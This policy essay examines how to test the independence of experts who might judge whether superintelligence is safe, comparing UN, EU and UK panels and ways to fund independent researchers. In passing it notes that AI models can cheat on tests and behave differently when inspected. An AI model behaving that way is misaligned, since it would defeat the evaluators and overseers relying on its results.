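An independent expert is someone who is competent to judge a question and has none of the ties to interested parties that a stated test rules out. Counting the independent experts on superintelligence therefore requires choosing a test first. Stephen Casper, for example, has promised never to work for a large technology company. His promise rules out a salary from one and, presumably, shares, but not research money, so he would pass some tests of independence and might fail others.

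### Three tests

Under the strict test, experts count as independent only if they have had no salary, equity, research money, compute, or model access from a frontier developer in the past three years. The middle test requires only that they have no current company pay or equity, and the disclosure test requires only that they publicly declare their ties.

| Test | What it guards against | What it costs |
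|---|---|---|
| Strict | Loyalty to a recent employer, hope of another grant, fear of losing access | Almost everyone who has recently seen inside a frontier model |
| Middle | The largest personal gains and losses from a ban | Grants, compute, access and hopes of a future job go unchecked |
| Disclosure | Secret ties | Readers have to guess how far each tie has affected each opinion |

The strict test needs an exception for ordinary paid queries, because otherwise a professor with a chatbot subscription would fail it. Even with that exception, three years is a long time in this field. Someone who passed the test in December 2026 would have had no privileged access to any model since December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released its first model that reasoned at length before answering.

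Ruth Hale would pass the middle test despite the grant, cloud credits and model access she gets from one developer, while the engineer who left a developer last year with a lot of its stock would fail. Because the test covers only current jobs and shareholdings, a researcher could resign and sell her shares the week before a panel met, then rejoin the company the week after. A one-year waiting period before and after the panel would prevent this, but it would also exclude some of the people with the most up-to-date knowledge.

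Requiring experts to disclose their ties to AI companies is the easiest test of independence to apply, and it excludes no one's knowledge. But disclosure doesn't remove bias. Company-sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor's product even when the funding is disclosed. Readers who know about a tie can discount the expert's opinion, but they don't know by how much.

### One hundred invented experts

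Suppose a government wants to know whether scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, and it draws up a list of 100 qualified people. The list's proportions are invented and only illustrate how the tests work.

| Group | People | Pass the strict test | Pass the middle test | Pass the disclosure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Dual affiliates | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
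| Former staff with equity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Academics with company grants or compute | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Outside evaluators with model access | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Government scientists with model access | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| People with no tie | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **7** | **35** | **100** |

Suppose the government also requires recent direct work on frontier models, and that 2 of the 7 and 20 of the 35 have done some. The two might have studied commercial models through ordinary paid queries. The 20 could be those two plus all eight evaluators, all five government scientists and five of the academics.

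Two people are too few to form a panel. If they disagreed, there would be no consensus to report, and if one of them took a company job, only the other would still be independent.

Twenty people could form a panel, but 18 of them would still depend on a developer, 13 for its consent to keep seeing its models and five for grants or compute. The middle test excludes the people with the most money at stake and leaves a group tied to developers mainly by access to their models.

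If disclosure were the only requirement, 65 of the 100 would have company pay or equity, and a panel of 20 drawn at random would include 13 of them on average. If the government defined consensus as two-thirds agreement, those 65 people would need only two others to reach it.

The requirement for direct work causes most of the scarcity. If the list also included 900 university researchers with a general knowledge of machine learning and no ties, 907 people would pass the strict test, but the requirement for direct work would exclude nearly all of the 900.

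Perhaps not every panel member needs such experience. Nobody has worked on superintelligence, because it doesn't exist. If a developer claimed to have proved that its design was controllable, mathematicians could check the proof without having used the model. If the claim instead rested on the model's test results, the panel would need people who know how models cheat on tests.

### The groups one by one

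Company staff know the most about the systems and have the most to lose from a ban. Their doubts deserve more weight than their reassurances, because an engineer who reports that her employer's safety method fails is putting her salary and shares at risk. This rule has exceptions, since a company that trails its rivals might gain from a ban that stopped all of them.

Researchers who hold posts at both a university and an AI company should be counted with company staff. The university post doesn't reduce the pay or shares they get from the company, though someone who works there one day a week has less at stake than someone who works there four. They have a university salary to fall back on, so a government could reasonably ask them to give up the company post before joining a panel.

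Former staff with equity could in principle pass the middle test by selling it. But shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges or permits the sale, so the developer might partly control which of its critics could qualify. Putting the shares in a trust wouldn't help much if the owner knew that the trust still held mostly those shares.

Academics with company grants or compute vary more in their independence than any other group. A panel could reasonably ignore $1,000 of query credits. It should treat a grant that funds a professor's students much like pay, because losing it would hurt people she is responsible for. A limit based on the size of the support would therefore be fairer than treating every grant alike, and it would exclude Hale.

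The evaluators and government scientists have recent knowledge without a company salary, which is what such a panel most needs. METR, which refuses company money, fits this description better than an evaluator that charges developers for its work. Developers can still decide not to invite evaluators or government scientists back. Government scientists are in a stronger position because their ministers can legislate if a company shuts them out, but they work for governments that may want their AI industries to grow.

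The seven people with no tie have the least to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, but most of them would have to rely on other people's accounts of how the newest models behave.

Retired researchers have no job to protect, though they may still own company shares. They become more independent the longer they have been gone, but they also know less about current work. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, so by May 2026 he had gone three years without a salary from it, while Google had trained several generations of models that he did not see from the inside. Retired researchers are most useful for questions on which knowledge goes out of date slowly, such as whether a new safety argument repeats an old mistake.

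Safety engineers from aviation, nuclear power or chemicals would mostly pass the strict test but fail the requirement for direct work. Excluding them for that reason would be a mistake, because judging risk is their profession. Their experience has limits, since an AI system might behave differently when inspected and a reactor doesn't. A few may also have an indirect interest, for example if their employer sells electricity to data centres.

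None of the three tests covers the financial tie between a nonprofit's staff and donors who hold strong views on AI risk. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* gives the example of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which according to Politico was "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic.

### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the body that most resembles a global panel of AI experts, uses something close to the disclosure test. Its 40 members serve for three years. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, both when they seek nomination and for as long as they serve. An earlier UN draft (2025) would only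 have encouraged disclosure. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't join, though employees of AI companies can.

The UN's *Panel Members* lists at least six members with company posts. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the business software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Román Orús is a co-founder and executive of Multiverse Computing.

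Only Barral and Nickel clearly work for frontier developers, so judging by employment alone, up to 38 of the 40 would pass the middle test. The list doesn't cover shares, grants or compute, so it doesn't show, for example, whether Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese research laboratory, still owns any of the company.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the members "independent of any government, company, or institution" at a press conference, according to a UN transcript. They are independent only in the sense that they speak for themselves and don't take instructions from their employers, who can still promote or dismiss them. Membership is also unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. This favours people with a salary from somewhere else.

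The UN's *FAQ* gives disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the two safeguards of the panel's impartiality, and adds that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026) that the panel had published none of its members' declarations of interest. They compared it with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database; the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The critics are hardly opposed to having a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

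Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, gives a more favourable account. He reports that the UN assessed declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on measures where necessary, including recusal (stepping aside from a particular decision). The two accounts are compatible, because the UN may have checked its members carefully even though outsiders can't judge how well without seeing the declarations or knowing who stepped aside from which decisions.

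According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, governments left these matters vague on purpose because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. The resolution they passed doesn't explain how the panel should settle its rules of procedure. The IPCC and its equivalent for biodiversity each have an assembly of member states that sets such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

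Some concerns about the panel do not involve salaries. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes how Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A tie to a donor who also invests in a developer is more distant than a salary from that developer, but even the strict test would miss it.

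The panel's first publication, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), presents its findings as "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point. This wording is close to that of the consensus condition, but the panel hasn't published a threshold for consensus or a method for deciding when scientists agree, so a legislature couldn't borrow one from it. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel smoothed over disagreements that its mandate required it to document.

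### The EU panel

The European Union chose a test closer to the middle one for the 60 scientists who help it enforce its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), candidates can't work for or have a contract with any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model when they apply or during their two-year term. The Commission appointed the 60 on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

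Candidates also declare their jobs, consultancies, advisory posts, expert testimony and research support over the past five years, along with current investments above €10,000 in any one relevant company. They report the relevant interests of their spouses, children and parents too. The Commission publishes members' forms.

A declared interest doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. Officials can reject her, or appoint her but exclude her from certain meetings, the drafting of an opinion, or a vote.

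How many of the 100 invented experts this rule would admit depends on what counts as a contract. If only employment and paid work count, the rule excludes the 55 company staff and dual affiliates and leaves 45, including the ten former employees with equity, whose shares officials would consider case by case. If research grants, compute grants and model access agreements also count, it leaves not many more than the seven people with no tie. Taken literally, the rule would even exclude someone who pays for a chatbot subscription, though the Commission presumably doesn't apply it that way.

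The rule would also exclude many people who don't work for frontier developers. For example, it would disqualify a data scientist at a company that sells a small AI tool for sorting invoices, although a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect her employer.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have a larger part in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that Britain commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired. A panel advises the chair on the report's content. Its members represent the 30 countries that Britain invited to its AI Safety Summit, and the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Members must be nominated. Canada, for example, nominated its chief science adviser, and Brazil nominated a computer science professor from São Paulo.

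Kahl reports that the chair decides the Report's scope and selects its writers and senior advisers, so its independence depends largely on who holds that post. Bengio, the chair, is an academic who founded Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila, without inviting other bids, a £720,000 contract to support the Report, citing Bengio's role as chair. British law required officials to assess conflicts of interest before signing. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that someone had made the assessment.

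Kahl describes a second overlap. Bengio sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and LawZero has won a grant of up to £697,756 from the fund. In October 2026 the government told the Lords that the board takes no part in choosing grants, but it did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared or when they had stepped aside. Kahl stresses that he is questioning the institutions, not accusing Bengio, and nothing he reports involves pay from a frontier developer. Bengio's known ties are to governments and nonprofits, so a test for company money would not detect them.

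### Cancer panels and drug committees

Other fields have had to judge a product when many of the people who know it best have ties to its makers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, brings scientists together to decide whether a substance causes cancer. Under its rules, revised in 2019, the members who write and approve the evaluation must have no conflicting interests. A scientist who has a conflict but knows something the group needs can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussions but can't draft the passages that describe or interpret the cancer data, or take part in the final evaluation. IARC invites only a few, and only when necessary.

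IARC has applied this rule to campaigners as well as companies. When it reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, the statistician Christopher Portier attended as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund. He had previously chaired the committee that recommended the review. Denying him a vote did not undo that earlier influence, and someone who helped choose a superintelligence panel's questions could have similar influence without a vote.

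The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, asks committees of outside experts for advice. Federal law generally bars these experts from taking part in decisions that would affect their own finances. The agency can waive this rule if its need for an expert's help outweighs the conflict of interest, but it has to publish its reasons before the meeting. An expert with a waiver may vote, unlike an IARC specialist.

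*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Removing the votes of people with conflicts would not have reversed the result of any meeting studied. This reassuring finding depends on the make-up of the committees, where fewer than a third of participants had declared a conflict. Of the 100 invented AI experts, 65 have company pay or equity.

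Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed committee votes from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review voted for the product about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for members with no ties. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such bias.

That finding may not apply to superintelligence. Approving one company's drug often hurts its rivals, so an expert paid by both the company and a rival has reasons to lean either way. Lifting a ban on superintelligence would let every developer proceed, so money from each additional developer would give an expert another reason to favour lifting it.

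### Should insiders testify but not decide?

The case for giving company staff the same role as IARC's invited specialists is that a panel could use their knowledge without letting them decide a question their own income depends on. It could ask engineers from two rival companies to look for faults in each other's evidence. The public would also find it easier to accept a verdict reached without company employees voting, because people who supported a ban out of distrust of AI companies would not be reassured if those companies' employees had voted to end it.

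Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN panel. A committee of experts would consult a separate council of industry representatives, from large developers and smaller firms, about new risks and trends. Up to three people with industry ties could also join each working group. The UN in effect rejected this separation when it made company employees full members.

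But witnesses can have a great deal of influence without a vote. If panel members can't check what an engineer tells them, they may adopt her account, and she never has to sign or defend the conclusion. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators discovered the faked records only on their third visit. A panel that spent an afternoon listening to a company's presentation would have been unlikely to find them. Company witnesses may also need their employer's permission to speak about unreleased models.

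Taking away insiders' votes could also remove some of the most worried people from the decision. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would lose his vote along with colleagues who think the danger is small.

When a panel is deciding whether to lift a ban, it is probably better to let insiders testify but not vote, provided the panel can obtain documents as well as testimony. The EU panel has a limited power to obtain information without relying on a developer's goodwill. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a third of its members can support a request for information from an AI company, which the Commission then sends. The EU's AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or sees a risk to security or confidentiality.

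A panel could protect dissenting insiders by publishing a written reply to every substantial objection they raise. This would give Hubinger's warnings some influence without giving a vote to colleagues who offer reassurances. Companies might use the same right to overwhelm a panel with objections to a finding they disliked, so somebody would have to decide which objections were substantial.

### Does independence belong to people or to panels?

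A rule for individuals is easy to state and to check, because the EU can look at a candidate's contracts. A rule for the whole panel requires a judgement about balance, and whoever makes that judgement gains power over the result. Balance is also hard to achieve if most of the available candidates have ties to the same industry. Adding a Meta employee to a panel that already includes somebody from Google DeepMind makes it more varied but no less dependent on the industry.

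On the other hand, no individual has everything that such a panel needs. Each of the seven invented experts with no tie would pass any test of independence, but only two of them would know much at first hand about current models. An evaluator who depends on access and a nuclear engineer who has never used a frontier model could correct each other's mistakes. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation applies to the panel as a whole. It allows company staff but prevents any one company from supplying a large share of the members.

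Examining members also won't reveal every threat to independence. Tucker and colleagues note that the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the UN panel, which has not said how much each gives or on what conditions. They want donors to pay into a common fund so that no donor can be linked to a particular finding. They add that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, but uses evidence from developers for many of its claims about what AI can do. Forty members with no company ties would face the same problem if they had no other evidence.

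Agreement between panels can also mislead. Kahl reports that Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Each appointment makes sense, since he is among the field's most distinguished scientists. But if all four bodies reached the same view of superintelligence, a legislature shouldn't count that as four separate confirmations.

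A government can combine the two approaches, using one rule to decide which individuals may vote and another to set the panel's mix. From the invented pool of 100, it could appoint the seven people with no tie and five of the evaluators and government scientists, chosen so that no two depend solely on the same developer's goodwill. It could then add three safety engineers from other industries, who were not in the pool. None of the 15 would have company pay or equity, and five would depend on developers for access. If a finding that superintelligence was safe needed 12 votes, neither those five nor the other ten could pass it alone, and at least two people who had seen inside a frontier model would have to agree.

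## Can the number of independent experts be increased?

Only two of the 100 invented experts had recent experience of frontier models and no tie to a developer. A government that wants more such experts could offer academics computing power, money and access that don't come from a developer, or employ experts itself. Several of these measures would reduce one kind of dependence but create another.

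### Public computing power

Britain owns the machines that it lends to researchers through the AI Research Resource, which opened in July 2025. In April 2026, the Isambard-AI cluster in Bristol had about 5,448 NVIDIA chips and the Dawn cluster in Cambridge had about 1,024 Intel chips, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither had grown since the service opened. Researchers, start-ups and small companies use it free of charge, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) has committed more than £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030.

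If an Isambard chip does about as much work as an H100, Ruth Hale's 10,000-hour project would occupy the machine for less than two hours, and the machine could run more than 4,500 projects of that size in a year. It could support a great deal of academic safety research, though it also has to serve everyone else who works on AI. It could not let academics train frontier models as well. Demand can also quickly exceed supply. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, reports that Canadian academics' demand for such chips grew 25-fold after 2013 and that the national platform could meet only 20% of it.

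The American equivalent depends more on companies. Government Executive (2026) reports that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and is becoming permanent. It connects researchers with computing power, data and models from federal agencies, universities and companies such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Bruch also reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run a new operations centre.

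That sum pays for management and coordination, not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NAIRR). An earlier plan for NAIRR would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. Brookings called that modest, since Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019 alone. A Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket would write NAIRR into law, but the programme would still rely on contributions from agencies, states and non-governmental organisations.

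A professor who gets computing time through NAIRR has a weaker tie to NVIDIA than one who applies to the company directly, as long as public officials choose the projects. NVIDIA could still stop contributing to NAIRR, but it can't take back the chips in Bristol. Neither service would give Hale the weights of a developer's closed model.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has grown quickly. It reported just over 30 technical staff on an early page and more than 100 on a later one, plus policy and operations teams. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, gives a total of about 100 employees, but the newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

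Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, roughly nine times the $10 million that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives. In October 2026 the British government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly twice the current annual budget.

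The institute still pays far less than companies do. A job advertisement described by The Stack, from January 2025 or earlier, offered a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, which lets the institute pay more than the civil service's fixed pay bands permit. The total was about $140,000 to $180,000, while an American AI researcher at the 90th percentile of industry pay earned $517,000 in 2021.

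Some people choose the AI Security Institute over technology companies. Xander Davies, who leads its team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The institute's careers page advertises early access to unreleased models and ample computing power, which few universities can offer. The institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but some posts need a security clearance that usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain.

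How well the institute keeps staff is harder to assess. Its careers page lists a chief scientist and a research director as former staff. The former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had come from Google DeepMind but did not go back to a developer when he left. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the institute his favourite job to date and says he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to California and start a nonprofit.

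According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several staff had taken sick leave for stress, partly because of the intense schedule for testing unreleased models. None of this is a turnover rate, but even if only one in ten of the technical staff left each year, the institute would need ten qualified recruits a year just to stay the same size.

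Developers also recruit from government. Matt Clifford helped build the taskforce that became the institute, and he chaired ARIA, a public research funding agency, for four years. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he resigned in September 2026 because of his job at Anthropic, and stresses that nobody has accused him of impropriety. A government could make its experts wait a year before joining a developer, but the rule might deter recruits who are already accepting lower pay.

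Even with more money, the institute would still depend on companies for access to their models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. By September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

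The institute depends on access, but its conclusions have not been reassuring. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. The Straits Times reported the letter in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter comes close to answering the question in the consensus condition, but it is weaker evidence of independence because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already been calling for slower progress.

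A new British laboratory for biological security will have a stronger tie to the companies. The government is giving it £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory's main task is detecting biological threats, not evaluating its donors. But if a minister later asked its scientists whether the donors' models could help someone make a pathogen, they would be assessing companies they relied on for much of their computing.

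### Pooled safety funds

A pooled fund collects money from several donors, which can include AI companies, and someone other than the donors chooses the projects. Stephen Casper would accept company money on those terms. The largest British example is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs. In February 2026 the institute announced the fund's first 60 projects and a total of £27 million. That averages at most £450,000 per project, more than ten times the list price of Hale's experiment.

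If Hale publishes a finding that embarrasses one of the donors, that donor can't cancel her grant. It could still leave the fund, which would matter a great deal if it had supplied half the money. Limiting each donor's share would reduce this risk, as would requiring donors to pay several years in advance.

Pooling has less effect on which topics researchers study. A fund for making AI safe will support people with ideas for doing so, while a researcher who suspects that nobody can make superintelligence safe may have no project to propose. Ten years of such grants could produce a field that is financially independent of the companies but more optimistic than it would otherwise be. A fund could correct for this by reserving some money for attempts to break safety methods or prove their limits.

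### Embedded evaluators and auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access. This would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, who depended on OpenAI to select their evidence. An embedded evaluator could search the records herself and follow up suspicions promptly.

The promises are voluntary, so either company could end or narrow the arrangement. An evaluator who spends years in the same office may also come to share her hosts' assumptions, even if a nonprofit pays her. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would help, though they would need time to learn each new company's systems.

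The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois law, by contrast, will require independent audits from 2028. Audits could also become an international expectation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists checks by independent experts among four guardrails that Britain wants the G20 countries to adopt.

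Developers are the obvious choice to pay the auditors. But if each developer chooses its own auditor, a firm that writes harsh reports may lose the contract to a more lenient one. A register of auditors, which California lawmakers proposed in a 2025 bill, would let the public see who is doing the work and could give people somewhere to report misconduct, but registered auditors could still be afraid of losing clients.

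A government could instead charge developers a levy and assign the auditors itself. In the United States, fees from listed companies already support the board that inspects financial audit firms, though the companies still choose their auditors. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on a company at the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold would raise $500,000, enough to pay two or three auditors the top salary in the UK institute's advertisement.

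Finding the people would be harder than paying them. Putting a team of five in each of the accord's six companies would take 30 auditors. That is more than METR's entire technical staff of 25 and equal to nearly a third of the UK institute's. Hiring them from those organisations would not add to the number of independent experts and would weaken the organisations' own testing. New auditors would need to learn on real systems, so the companies would have to admit trainees as well as experts. Accident investigators and financial auditors could handle the work on records and procedures, and many of them could start sooner than a student who has yet to begin a doctorate.

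Once the auditors were trained, the companies they audit would want to hire them. A levy that funded higher pay would help keep them, and a waiting period would stop an auditor from negotiating a job with a company while writing a report on it.

### Leave, pay and routes back to universities

A university can limit how long a professor may work for a company before she has to return or resign. This costs almost nothing, and it frees her post if she doesn't return. It may not bring many people back, if Joey Gonzalez's forecast about his colleagues is right. Limiting joint posts, for example to one day a week at the company, would protect teaching and reduce the professor's stake in the company, but she would not be independent because the company would still pay her.

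Higher pay would keep some experts independent. A Brookings paper recommends an American version of the Canada Research Chairs, which give selected academics competitive salaries and research grants. The paper comes from an MIT project whose funders include Microsoft, IBM and the US National Science Foundation.

Matching the companies' best offers would be expensive. ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) cites The Atlantic's rough count of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. Paying each of them the full gap between the top 1% of industry and university pay, about $1.5 million a year, would cost about $120 million a year, well above the UK institute's annual budget. Many professors would return for less, but others left for reasons besides money. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget for frontier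 safety research.

Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that universities should not enter a pay race, because wage inequality within them has been growing for decades and the money might come from the same billionaires who back the technology companies. Smaller pay supplements for researchers under 40 look like better value, because these researchers earn less than older colleagues and are much more likely to leave.

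Brookings also proposes admitting more immigrants with AI skills, so that universities could still recruit good people after the companies had hired the ones they wanted. This would increase the number of experts at little public cost. Since most new AI PhDs go into industry, however, many of the newcomers probably would too.

Making it easier for company researchers to move to universities might add more independent experts than any of these measures, because they would bring recent knowledge of frontier systems. Universities currently make this difficult. Company researchers publish much less, so an engineer who applies for a professorship after five years in industry may look less productive than an applicant who never left academia. Hiring committees could accept confidential references or internal reports in place of some papers. Universities could also offer her a salary for two years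 while she rebuilt a research group, on condition that she sold her company shares, if the company allowed the sale.

### Can outsiders keep up?

The main objection to all of these measures is that an expert who never works at the frontier falls behind within months. Some of the evidence comes from *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), by Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who turned down jobs at AI companies. They write that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of those the public can use. Citing OpenAI, they add that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. If this is right, outsiders see older systems and learn more slowly. Chandar and Frazier fear that expertise is concentrating in a "Silicon Tower".

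*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post, lists research that benefits from being done inside an AI developer, including testing a new model for specific dangers, deliberately building models that misbehave to test safety methods on them, and finding ways to supervise systems more capable than people.

The objection is strong for that research but weaker for work that doesn't require the newest model, such as checking a safety proof or showing that a company ran too few tests to detect a rare failure.

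Outsiders can also work at the frontier without joining a company. The UK institute did so with Mythos, as did the evaluators who spent three weeks at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their work answers the objection as long as access continues, but Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model, which suggests that access may not continue. A legal right of access for government institutes or assigned auditors would make this answer much stronger.

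Rotation is another possible answer, but its value depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a panel needs 20 people with current inside knowledge and recruits them as they leave developers. It would need 20 new people a year if their knowledge stays useful for a year, but 80 if it lasts only three months. Eighty is more than three times METR's technical staff, and each recruit would have to give up company pay and shares.
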